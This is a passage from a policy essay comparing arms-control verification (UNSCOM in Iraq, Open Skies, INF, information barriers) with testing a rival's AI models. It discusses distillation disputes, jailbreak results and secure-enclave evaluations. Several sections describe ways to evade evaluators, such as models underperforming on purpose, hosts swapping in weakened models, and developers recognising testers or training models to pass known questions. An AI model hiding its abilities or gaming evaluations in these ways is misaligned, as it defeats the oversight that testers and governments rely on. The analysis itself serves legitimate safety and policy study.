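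The American defence policy think tank NIPP (2026) also doubts that arms control suits AI. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose technology whose inputs include computing power, chip factories and talent.

The evidence for placing AI in the dead zone is weaker than it seems, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe rated. They considered only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies such as electricity that merely improve other things, partly because states have little reason to limit them. Their 2025 chapter compares AI to electricity. Their reasoning may still apply to AI, but they had not tested it on this kind of technology.

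Their argument also concerns limits on military uses. A rule about what a model can do, such as whether it can guide somebody through making a pathogen, does not require a tester to distinguish military models from civilian ones. Low distinguishability therefore matters less for such a rule, but high integration matters just as much, because the model being tested may be the one that the rival's companies and armed forces rely on.

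*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that states could not control AI in general but argues that they could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Building it would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy or army depends on it yet because it does not exist. States could reduce the remaining risk of exposing military secrets by keeping the computers that train such a system away from those that run military AI. They might also tolerate some leaks, because an uncontrolled race would be so dangerous for everyone.

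This exception depends on recognising the dangerous projects. The paper concedes that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make that harder. Daley points out that one cluster of computers may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Some models also gain abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, which involves no new training that a satellite could detect. The exception helps least with testing, which requires a finished system that people may already be using.

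*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more hopeful about AI in general and proposes ways of checking large-scale AI that would not expose secrets. In the worked example's terms, these methods are meant to reduce *a*.

### How well the theories explain Iraq

Coe and Vaynman present Iraq as a country where the trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting other secrets was too severe for any deal. They rely largely on Koblentz's evidence that Saddam resisted inspectors to protect himself. Their model fits the dispute over buildings well, because the units that hid weapons work also guarded the president. American intelligence then made the trade-off worse. If The Washington Post was right that antennas were hidden in UNSCOM's camera system, those antennas exposed Iraq's army without giving the inspectors more proof of disarmament.

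The model explains the dispute over sanctions less well. In the model, A is supposed to reward B for complying, but Washington opposed automatic relief even if Iraq disarmed, and Saddam complained about this for years. Coe and Vaynman go too far when they claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted inspections of any kind, which would have prevented the war. A government that expects no reward has little reason to admit inspectors, even if they would learn only whether it was complying.

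Iraq's behaviour in 2002 also only partly fits the model. The model implies that a state will accept more exposure when the alternative gets worse, and Saddam did open his palaces once he faced an invasion. The United States invaded anyway, the outcome the security requirement is meant to prevent. But there is little sign that anything the inspectors learned that winter made the United States more willing to attack.

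Distinguishability helps explain which weapons gave UNSCOM the most trouble. Biotechnology is in the dead zone, and in 1999 the Security Council's panel was especially concerned about gaps in what it knew of Iraq's biological weapons. Integration explains less, because secrets such as where Saddam slept were unrelated to how widely Iraq used fermenters. Coe and Vaynman's concept of "colocated" secrets fits these better, since it covers anything sensitive that happens to be in the same place as the object of an inspection.

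The idea that inspecting a technology with few uses is fairly safe is harder to defend in Iran's case. Coe and Vaynman noted that the 2015 nuclear deal opened reactors and centrifuge plants to close monitoring but left out military bases, where a visit might have given the United States information about targets. But in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear plants themselves, so an inspector who saw only those plants could still have learned what mattered most to an attacker.

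### Whether Open Skies fits

The model's two inequalities do not strictly apply to the Open Skies Treaty, which limited no weapons. In the model, B promises not to arm and A rewards B for it, but the treaty's members promised only to allow overflights of their territory. The treaty still counts as arms control under the broad definition in Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which includes measures to reduce the fear of surprise attack. Coe and Vaynman also mention overflights as one kind of openness.

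The model's reasoning can still be useful if "cheating" means secretly preparing an attack. Tanks and combat aircraft are easy to distinguish from tractors and airliners, but they are usually at bases full of other military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe found that, for such technologies, states usually restrict what inspectors can do. The treaty's rules follow that pattern. A resolution limit of 30 centimetres and a ban on radio receivers still let the visitors spot an armoured division but hid much of the detail about its equipment.

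Russia's stated reason for leaving the Open Skies Treaty also fits the theory. After the United States withdrew, the treaty exposed Russia about as much as before but gave it less in return.

The American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty fits the model less well. The complaint about digital cameras did concern collateral information, but the public evidence suggested only a modest gain for Russia. The disputes over Georgia's breakaway regions and the Crimean airfield were about who owned territory, and the model does not account for an administration that disliked treaties in general.

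It also does not account for information that is valuable because a government can show it to others, such as Open Skies photographs. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) call the flights critical to how the United States dealt with Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. A state with excellent satellites might therefore still value openness.

### What each side knows about the other

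Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know every number in the model, and that A is uncertain only about whether B is secretly arming. Their own account of Iraq contradicts this, because they write that Washington was largely unaware of how dangerous inspections looked to Saddam. In the model, A would have understood why B refused. Saddam's fear could still block a deal, so their main argument holds. But under their assumption, the misunderstanding that helped to cause the 2003 war could not have happened.

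Egel and Vaynman conclude that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can change. This can happen even when its weapons and factories stay the same. The Soviet Union had long refused intrusive inspections, but in the mid-1980s its leaders decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would embarrass the armed forces without weakening them. This change, along with narrower inspections and a sensor for checking missiles as they left a factory, made possible the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles.

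In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival can even help governments reach arms control agreements. The book catalogues about 225 such agreements since 1713 and links them to political upheaval, such as a change of leader or public unrest. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat will not negotiate. If upheaval in the rival state brings that estimate closer to 50%, a deal becomes worth the risk, as long as monitoring is strict. Upheaval can also worry governments that had been cooperating informally, and they may then want a written agreement with light reporting.

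The origin of Open Skies fits this argument. Bush revived the idea while Mikhail Gorbachev was transforming Soviet policy, and the members signed the treaty three months after the Soviet Union dissolved. But one treaty is weak support, and a change of leadership in Washington later helped end American membership.

### Politics at home

Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics is a problem for arms control only because the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting other secrets is usually severe. Hawks in one country demand thorough monitoring, which the other country finds too dangerous to accept. Earlier scholars often blamed domestic politics itself for the failure of arms control.

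Politicians have more freedom to choose what counts as thorough than this suggests. Daley recalls the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both figures were political judgements, not scientific ones, about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

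In the model, B's temptation to cheat determines how much detection A needs. In practice, opponents of a deal can treat any remaining doubt as a reason to demand more access. More access increases the other side's fear of spying, so that side reveals less and the doubt grows. Daley expects this loop to be especially strong for AI. Egel and Vaynman warn that domestic pressure for more transparency than a deal needs can destroy the deal.

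Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that governments have to want an agreement before inspections become an issue. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened the superpowers into wanting one, and Weisiger saw nothing comparable in recent years. Each government also worries that if it looks eager, its rival will demand concessions on something else. This does not refute the theory, since a shared interest in an agreement may be necessary but not sufficient. However, a failure to negotiate is not, by itself, evidence of a severe trade-off.

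### Who rated the cases

Both theories depend on how their authors interpreted history. Coe and Vaynman already knew whether each negotiation had succeeded when they judged how severe its trade-off was. Vaynman and Volpe rated each technology as high or low on the two properties in their theory. They published their criteria, and Coe and Vaynman quote officials who worried about inspections at the time, which helps guard against judging cases to fit the theories.

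Even so, the same events can support different explanations. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles from orbit. Vaynman and Volpe give more importance to the silos, which made missiles easier to tell from space rockets. For the INF Treaty, *Enemies in Agreement* emphasises each side's doubts about the other's politics, while Coe and Vaynman emphasise safer inspections. All these explanations could be partly right, which makes it hard to say how much the trade-off itself contributed.

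### Whether testing for shared dangers is arms control

Coe and Vaynman's model is about a state, B, that wants weapons and a rival that wants to stop it. They set aside the possibility that B would not arm even without an agreement, because the two states would then have nothing to agree on. Testing whether an AI system would help a terrorist make a pathogen comes close to that situation, because neither government wants the system to help. The state that built the system may not know whether it would, whereas in the model B always knows whether it has tried to arm. If the state being tested does not want to deceive the testers, the transparency requirement is much easier to meet.

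The security requirement remains, because testers looking for dangerous biological skills may also learn how good their rival's best model is. A host's motives can also be mixed. The ability to find flaws in software is dangerous in criminals' hands but useful to the host's own intelligence service, which may not want a rival to learn how strong that ability is. The host is then tempted again to deceive testers about dangers of this kind.

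Daley considers an arrangement that falls between a shared safety test and a limit on weapons. The United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let monitors check the declarations. Like Open Skies, this would give each side warning without limiting what either could build. Daley thinks this plausible only if neither government expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that was ahead and hoped to win outright would hurt its chances by warning its rival.

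Better technology would not necessarily make such a deal easier. Software that can detect an undeclared training run in a laboratory's records might also reveal the laboratory's schedule or how reliable its computers are. A government that hands over records today has to consider what its rival could learn from them with future AI. Progress in AI could therefore raise *a* along with *τ*.

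## What a rival could learn by testing an AI system

How much collateral information testers gain depends on the access the host gives them. They might only type questions into a public chatbot, or they might walk through the data centre where a company is training its next model. The developer can also learn about the testers, because it can usually see what they ask.

### Questions to a released model

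Anybody with an account can check how a released model behaves. A foreign tester can find out whether it refuses to help make a nerve agent, how well it writes software and whether the developer's published description is accurate. But the tester cannot see what the model would do without its refusals, or whether the company has a stronger model it hasn't released.

A rival can use a public model's answers to train a weaker model of its own, a practice called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that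 models read and write, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round American developers' geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams.

The Chinese companies could argue that distillation is an ordinary research technique, and the US agencies concede that it is legitimate and useful. The agencies object to the scale of the campaigns and to how the companies got access, which the agencies say broke the terms of use of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They also call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

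The agencies' accusation lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The mismatch may be only careless dating, and it does not disprove the wider charge.

Even if the agencies exaggerated, the dispute makes testing harder. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. A rival government's testers, sending thousands of probing questions from abroad, would look much like distillers. Unless they had announced themselves, they might be measuring answers that the developer had deliberately made worse.

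Americans face fewer obstacles to testing Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so American testers can study them at home without asking anyone. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. With released AI models, the United States is therefore closer to the position of the Soviet Union in 1955, which had more to lose from mutual flights because it was more secretive.

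### Questions to an unreleased model

A government that fears a rival's model is dangerous would want it tested before release. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties with such a test. Testers have to be sure they are examining the right model, the process has to be secure for both sides, and the test has to work. A host could present an older or deliberately weakened model, and testers who saw only its answers might not notice.

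The testers would also learn that the model exists and roughly how good it is. A single score on a well-known benchmark could show a rival government how far ahead or behind its own companies are. Repeated visits would also show how fast the host was progressing. If the host's best unreleased model scored 50 in January, 60 in May and 75 in September, the testers would know that progress was speeding up and could guess when a later model would reach 90. Repeated Open Skies photographs of the same airbase built up knowledge in a similar way.

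An ordinary test is probably too small for distillation on the scale that the US agencies describe. If testers ask 1,000 questions five times each, because a model's answers vary, and the answers average 1,500 tokens, they collect 7.5 million tokens, which is less than 1% of a billion. But the agencies say the Chinese companies also extracted chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and a few thousand good examples of reasoning about hard problems could be useful to a competitor. Tests in which a model works alone for hours also produce much more text.

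### Extra training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester learns little from a refusal about what the model can do. Someone who stole the model could remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on extra examples. Testers who can fine-tune a model can therefore measure what a thief could do with it. They send their examples to the developer, whose computers adjust the model's weights, and then test the altered model without holding a copy.

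Fine-tuning can also help expose a model that does badly on purpose. If its performance jumps after a few hundred examples, it probably had the ability all along. So a host trying to hide a dangerous ability would find it harder to fool testers who could fine-tune the model than testers who could only ask it questions.

But the testers would also learn how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and how quickly the model learns tasks that interest the testers' own armed forces. The developer would receive every training example the testers sent, and examples written by weapons specialists might be more sensitive than any of the model's outputs.

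### The weights

Testers who have the weights can run any test without the developer watching. They could also detect a substituted model if they were able to take a digital fingerprint of the model the company later put on sale and compare it with the fingerprint of the one they had examined. A computer calculates this fingerprint, a short code, from the file of weights, and identical files have the same fingerprint.

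A tester who leaves with a copy of the model's weights has the whole model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. The rival could run it, remove its refusals, adapt it for military work and use it to produce as much training data as it wanted. The developer could not take the copy back. Testers who only examined the weights on the developer's premises would get much less, though they would still see the model's size and internal structure.

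A rival with the weights would have the finished model, but could learn little from it about how the company chose its data, which experiments failed or what the company plans to build next. For that, the rival would need the company's records or employees.

### Data centres and staff

Inspectors might visit a data centre to check how many AI chips it has, or whether the chips are training a model larger than an agreement allows. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple version in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leaves the building. They argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet.

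This substitution usually exposes more of the host's secrets. For example, Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell what a chip was doing from its electricity use alone if a government was determined to cheat. They think it might be feasible if the inspectors also had temporary access to the code, but the code is one of the things a developer most wants to hide. Even without the code, inspectors could use the number of chips and the connections between them to estimate how large a model the developer could train next.

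*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, including interviewing staff. Interviews need no new technology and could expose a hidden project if people's answers conflicted, though a good liar might fool the interviewers. They also show inspectors which employees understand which parts of the work. Like the names of Iraq's germ-weapons scientists, a list of the people who understand a company's training methods would help a rival recruit them or break into their computers.

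Another of the six methods is national intelligence work, including human sources and intercepted communications. The Iraqi case suggests that this method may not be independent of the interviews. Once Iraq knew that UNSCOM was working with Israel, it had reason to suspect every inspector. If the same government sent both the interviewers and the spies, an AI company's staff might refuse to talk to either.

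### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently had unusually deep access to Anthropic, a leading developer. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff worked there to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says they also learned when unreleased models had become available to most employees. METR did not ask to try those models and was not given the chance.

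This access produced compliance information that outsiders could not have obtained. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for the risk that AI would accelerate AI research. Its public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up of less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

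In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers could not check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

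A competitor could use all of this. An estimate of how much a new method had improved training would show that the method was worth finding, and a list of bottlenecks would show where the company was struggling. But METR needed the same evidence to judge whether research was accelerating.

The redactions are weaker evidence of what a rival could learn than they may seem. They restricted what METR could publish but not what it could see, and METR was not working for a competitor. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell whether each deletion was necessary. METR was studying the pace of a company's research, whereas a government that wanted to know only whether one model could help a terrorist would need little of the redacted material.

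Anthropic has been just as careful with an allied country's parliament. Writing for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give the unredacted report to a British House of Commons committee, but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, under the same title, that commercial sensitivity was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Anthropic is very unlikely to show Chinese inspectors material that it will not show British MPs.

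### What the testers give away

When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record every question a government asks while testing it. Those questions can reveal which dangers the government takes seriously and how well it understands them, much as UNSCOM's requests for U-2 flights showed Washington where the inspectors were looking.

In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of AI safety in which rivals might cooperate. They judged that cooperation would be easier on shared protocols and research on verification methods than on evaluations and shared infrastructure, but did not rank the areas within each pair. For each area they asked whether cooperation would advance AI everywhere, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or let someone do deliberate harm, such as planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

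To test whether a model could attack a country's power grid or telephone network, testers may need to know a lot about how that grid or network works. Sharing the test with a rival could reveal where it is vulnerable. A test with a numerical score could also help someone trying to build a dangerous model, because they could use the score to check whether each new version was more dangerous than the last.

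Elicitation is also sensitive because a developer that sees how skilled testers work can copy their methods to improve its own models. A prompt or tool that brings out a model's hidden abilities also makes the model better at ordinary tasks. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Developers have since built the instruction into some of their models.

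The questions also lose value once the developer has seen them. A dishonest developer could train its next model to give harmless answers to exactly those questions, and an honest one might include them in its training data by accident. The testers would then need new questions, and good ones take specialists a long time to write.

### A test for dangerous biological help

Suppose a company has finished a new model, and a rival government wants to know whether the model would help someone with ordinary laboratory training make a pathogen. The rival and the company's own government agree on a test over a connection that the company controls. The testers put 300 questions to the model as the public would get it, then to a version that doesn't refuse. Biologists mark the answers. For comparison, volunteers try the same questions with only a search engine, because a model adds little danger by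 repeating what anyone can find online.

The test is supposed to show only whether the model helps much more than the search engine does. The table lists what else the two sides might learn.

| Subject | Developer before | Developer after | Testers before | Testers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model gives dangerous help | Its own test results | A second opinion, perhaps from better-informed specialists | The developer's word | Their own result, if they had the right model |
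| The model's general ability | Good knowledge | Little change | A guess from released models | A fair idea of how well it reasons about science |
| The safeguards | Its own attempts to break them | Which of the testers' approaches worked | What released models reveal | Which approaches worked |
| What the testers' government knows about biological weapons | Little | Hints from the choice of questions | Good knowledge | No change |
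| The testers' skill at elicitation | Little | The prompts and tools they used | Good knowledge | Some new experience |

Only the first row contains compliance information. The rest is collateral, though some of it is useful to both sides. If the testers got past the safeguards, for example, the developer could repair them before the release. The testers' government would also know about the weakness, and might be tempted to use it if the developer was slow to fix it.

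The testers could protect their secrets by using only questions from published textbooks. But they would learn little about whether the model can help with the steps where amateurs most often fail, which are the ones that matter. If they also held back their best elicitation methods, they might pass a dangerous model as safe. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described for the inspected state therefore also applies to the inspector.

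Testers could be more certain that a model gives dangerous help than that it doesn't, because they would have its answers as proof. If they got no such help, it might be because they asked the wrong questions or lacked the skill to get a useful answer. They would then have a reason to ask for the model to be fine-tuned, which would reveal more about both sides.

### How far Iraq and Open Skies carry over

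The Security Council could order Iraq to admit inspectors, so UNSCOM did not depend on Iraq's goodwill to be invited back. An AI developer, however, agrees to tests voluntarily and can change its mind. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

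Open Skies is closer in this respect because it rested on consent and reciprocity. Its members exchanged flight for flight, although some flights were worth more than others. An exchange of AI tests would be more unequal than that if one country had a clear lead. Testing the leader's model would show the follower what was possible, while the leader might learn little about how to build AI from testing the follower's. The follower could still be reluctant because a test might reveal how little it had, which was the British Admiralty's worry in 1932.

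The largest difference is that software can be copied whole. Open Skies crews could photograph bombers and UNSCOM's inspectors could examine missile factories, but they could not take them home. Someone who copies a model's weights has a working model, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. This makes the worst outcome of an AI inspection much worse than anything that could have happened on an observation flight. But it is an argument against giving testers the weights, and a much weaker one against letting them question the model.

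AI secrets may also go out of date faster than military ones. A photograph of a port can be useful for many years, but a model that leads the world today may be ordinary in a year. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic progressed about twice as fast in the past year as it had before. At that pace, a lead that once lasted twelve months would last six. Valuable tricks can also become common knowledge, as "think step by step" did.

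This is less reassuring because a test for dangerous abilities has to take place before the release, when the host's secrets are still fresh. Faster progress also makes a short lead more valuable while it lasts. And some collateral information goes out of date slowly, such as the names of the best researchers, the layout of a data centre or the design of its security systems.

Governments owned Iraq's weapons plants and nearly all the bases that most interested Open Skies crews, but private companies own the leading American AI models. These companies worry about one another as well as about China. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a parliamentary exchange, a British minister said on 3 December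 that the government's AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before their deployment. A company may therefore decide which models even an allied government sees. To offer Beijing a test of an American model, Washington would have to persuade the company or find the legal power to compel it.

Testing does resemble the Iraqi inspections in who would carry it out. Many of the people with the necessary skills work for AI companies or may want to. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict of interest review the person's work. UNSCOM's seconded inspectors came from national weapons laboratories, largely because people there had the skills it needed, and no rule could prevent them from taking home what they had learned in Iraq.

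### The case for sharing safety tests

Some of these fears may be exaggerated. A test measures a model without improving it, and both countries would suffer if a terrorist used either one's AI to start an epidemic. On this view, a government that has a good test should give it to its rival, as the United States shared the design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. The rival could then find and fix dangerous faults in its own models, and neither side would have to open its laboratories to the other.

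Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could write test questions together with limited risk, and could begin with subjects that involve few national secrets, such as false or biased answers. Research into what makes a test reliable is also unlikely to reveal much about current models. American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. By Bucknall and colleagues' count, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans.

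Rivals may also already know more than governments suppose. If the US agencies are right, Chinese companies have asked American models millions of questions without permission. A few thousand more from identified testers would add little to what China knows about released models. In return, the United States could see what worried the Chinese testers.

This argument is strong for sharing tests of ordinary faults but weaker for tests of abilities useful in war. Unlike the early permissive action links, a good test of biological or computer-hacking skills may contain the knowledge that makes those skills dangerous. Safety work can also make a model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can improve both its safety and its performance.

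A government that shared a test with a rival would not learn the result just by sharing it. The rival could run an excellent test for biological risks in private, find that its best model failed and release the model anyway. The government that supplied the test would still have to take the rival's word for the result. Sharing tests can help an honest developer, so it is most useful where both sides already want to avoid the danger. It provides little proof where one side might want to hide something.

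## Ways to test a rival's AI while revealing less

### Testing released models without permission

A government that wants evidence about a rival's AI can start by testing the models it already has access to. It needs no agreement to do this, just as it needs none to photograph missile silos from orbit. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has been testing Chinese models this way since 2025, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directed.

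In a comparison published that September, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek one. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. With it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

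CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that April. CAISI ran the published weights on rented computers, so it did not have to show the company its questions. DeepSeek had reported that V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI concluded from nine benchmarks that V4 was about eight months behind. The gap was widest on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

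CAISI is not a neutral examiner. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI", and CAISI develops its tests with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others. DeepSeek cannot check results that depend on private questions. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, even though this did not suit Lutnick's message.

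Chinese laboratories test American models too. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers compared the safety of their R1 model with that of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that jailbreaks made all the models more likely to give harmful answers and that R1 was among the more vulnerable, which was part of CAISI's later criticism. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, included American models in a 2025 study of dangerous abilities and judged that no model had crossed its red lines. Chinese testers usually have to send their questions to the American companies' computers.

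American testers had a similar problem in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot put it online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American institutes, came out between those dates. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their hacking tests, and they based their overall estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on these tasks, while the best American models managed it on 20 of them on average. However, in one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

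None of these methods can test a model that a developer has not released. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that tests of public products would miss a model that a government uses only for hacking or propaganda, or that a laboratory uses only for research. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers by their internet addresses or questions and give them tamer answers. Satellites had the same weakness in Iraq. Relying on satellites alone would have given Saddam no reason to fear inspectors in his palaces, but it would not have uncovered his biological weapons programme.

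### Measuring only what the agreement covers

In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. Coe and Vaynman recount that American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, instead let each side keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one plant in the other's country.

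The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a first stage much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans installed an X-ray scanner, CargoScan, at the gate. It imaged one section of each missile inside its canister, which was enough to tell the two types apart without showing how the SS-25 worked. The negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations elsewhere, but judged the risk tolerable.

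Even this narrow measurement led to a dispute. In March 1990, while the two governments were still arguing about how to operate the scanner, the plant shipped several missiles without letting the Americans scan them. An agreement to test AI would need to settle such details beforehand, including how many questions the testers could ask and what would happen if the equipment failed.

An AI test could be similarly narrow, for instance by checking only whether a model gives dangerous help with biology. But a model's score depends on how skilfully the testers question it, whereas an SS-20 has fixed dimensions. A narrow test could also miss a danger that nobody thought to include. UNSCOM could have used gate scanners at missile factories it already knew about, but they would not have helped it find equipment that Iraq was moving by truck.

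The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes a different approach called managed access. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for the listed chemicals. It may also have the inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is complying. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so inspectors had practised these rules only in exercises.

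A host can abuse such an arrangement, as UNSCOM found in Iraq. In June 1996 Rolf Ekéus agreed that only a few inspectors would at first enter sites that Iraq declared sensitive. In September 1997 a team waiting outside one of these sites filmed Iraqis moving files, burning documents and tipping ash into a river. A host needs time to cover its legitimate secrets, but it can also use that time to remove evidence. An AI company given a day to prepare could replace the model that the testers had come to see.

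### Information barriers

Nuclear warheads pose a harder version of the problem, because the measurement itself is secret. Radiation from a warhead can prove that it contains plutonium, but a full record would also reveal details of the design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system in which a detector inside a shielded box would check, for example, whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The inspectors would see only a green or red light.

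Such a box is called an information barrier. The host must trust that it does not secretly record or transmit the measurements, and the inspector must trust that it would not show green for a container of scrap metal. Britain and Norway, which began building a prototype together in 2007, found that random selection could help with both worries. Suppose a workshop makes ten identical boxes and somebody tampers with one. The two sides choose one box at random to use and take the other nine apart. They will miss the tampering only if they choose the altered box, a one in ten chance. If somebody tampers with two or more boxes, at least one of those will be among the nine taken apart.

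For AI, the equivalent of the green light might be a statement that a model scored below an agreed limit. This would hide the exact score only if the testers could not keep changing the limit. If they could ask whether a score out of 100 was above 50, then whether it was above 25 or 75, and so on, seven answers would give them the score to within one point. Both sides would have to fix the limit in advance and restrict how often the testers could repeat the test.

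An information barrier protects the host only if the raw data never leaves the device. In Iraq, such a barrier might have recorded the security units' radio traffic and released only the passages about hiding weapons. The system the NSA ran from March 1998 did nearly the opposite by withholding information from the inspectors rather than from the foreign power Iraq feared most.

On an Open Skies aircraft, software could have counted the tanks in each picture and then deleted the picture. This would have addressed the American complaint about photographs of power stations and ports. But much of the treaty's value to smaller members came from having photographs they could study themselves and show to other governments, and they would have lost these.

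### Sealed computers

The closest thing AI has to an information barrier is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts whatever it holds in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Outsiders can check this signed fingerprint to confirm that the enclave contains exactly the programs they approved.

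*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial in 2024 by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with the British AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. In place of secret material, they used public stand-ins, OpenAI's old GPT-2 model and five rows of biology data. The test took 28 minutes. The computers needed little more than one, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run and approving it.

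Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that evaluators previously had to show the company their questions or the company had to give them its weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how the new method avoids this:

1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave on a rented computer. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
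2. Each side checks the chip's signed fingerprint.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may hide parts of its own, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, none of which can send data out.
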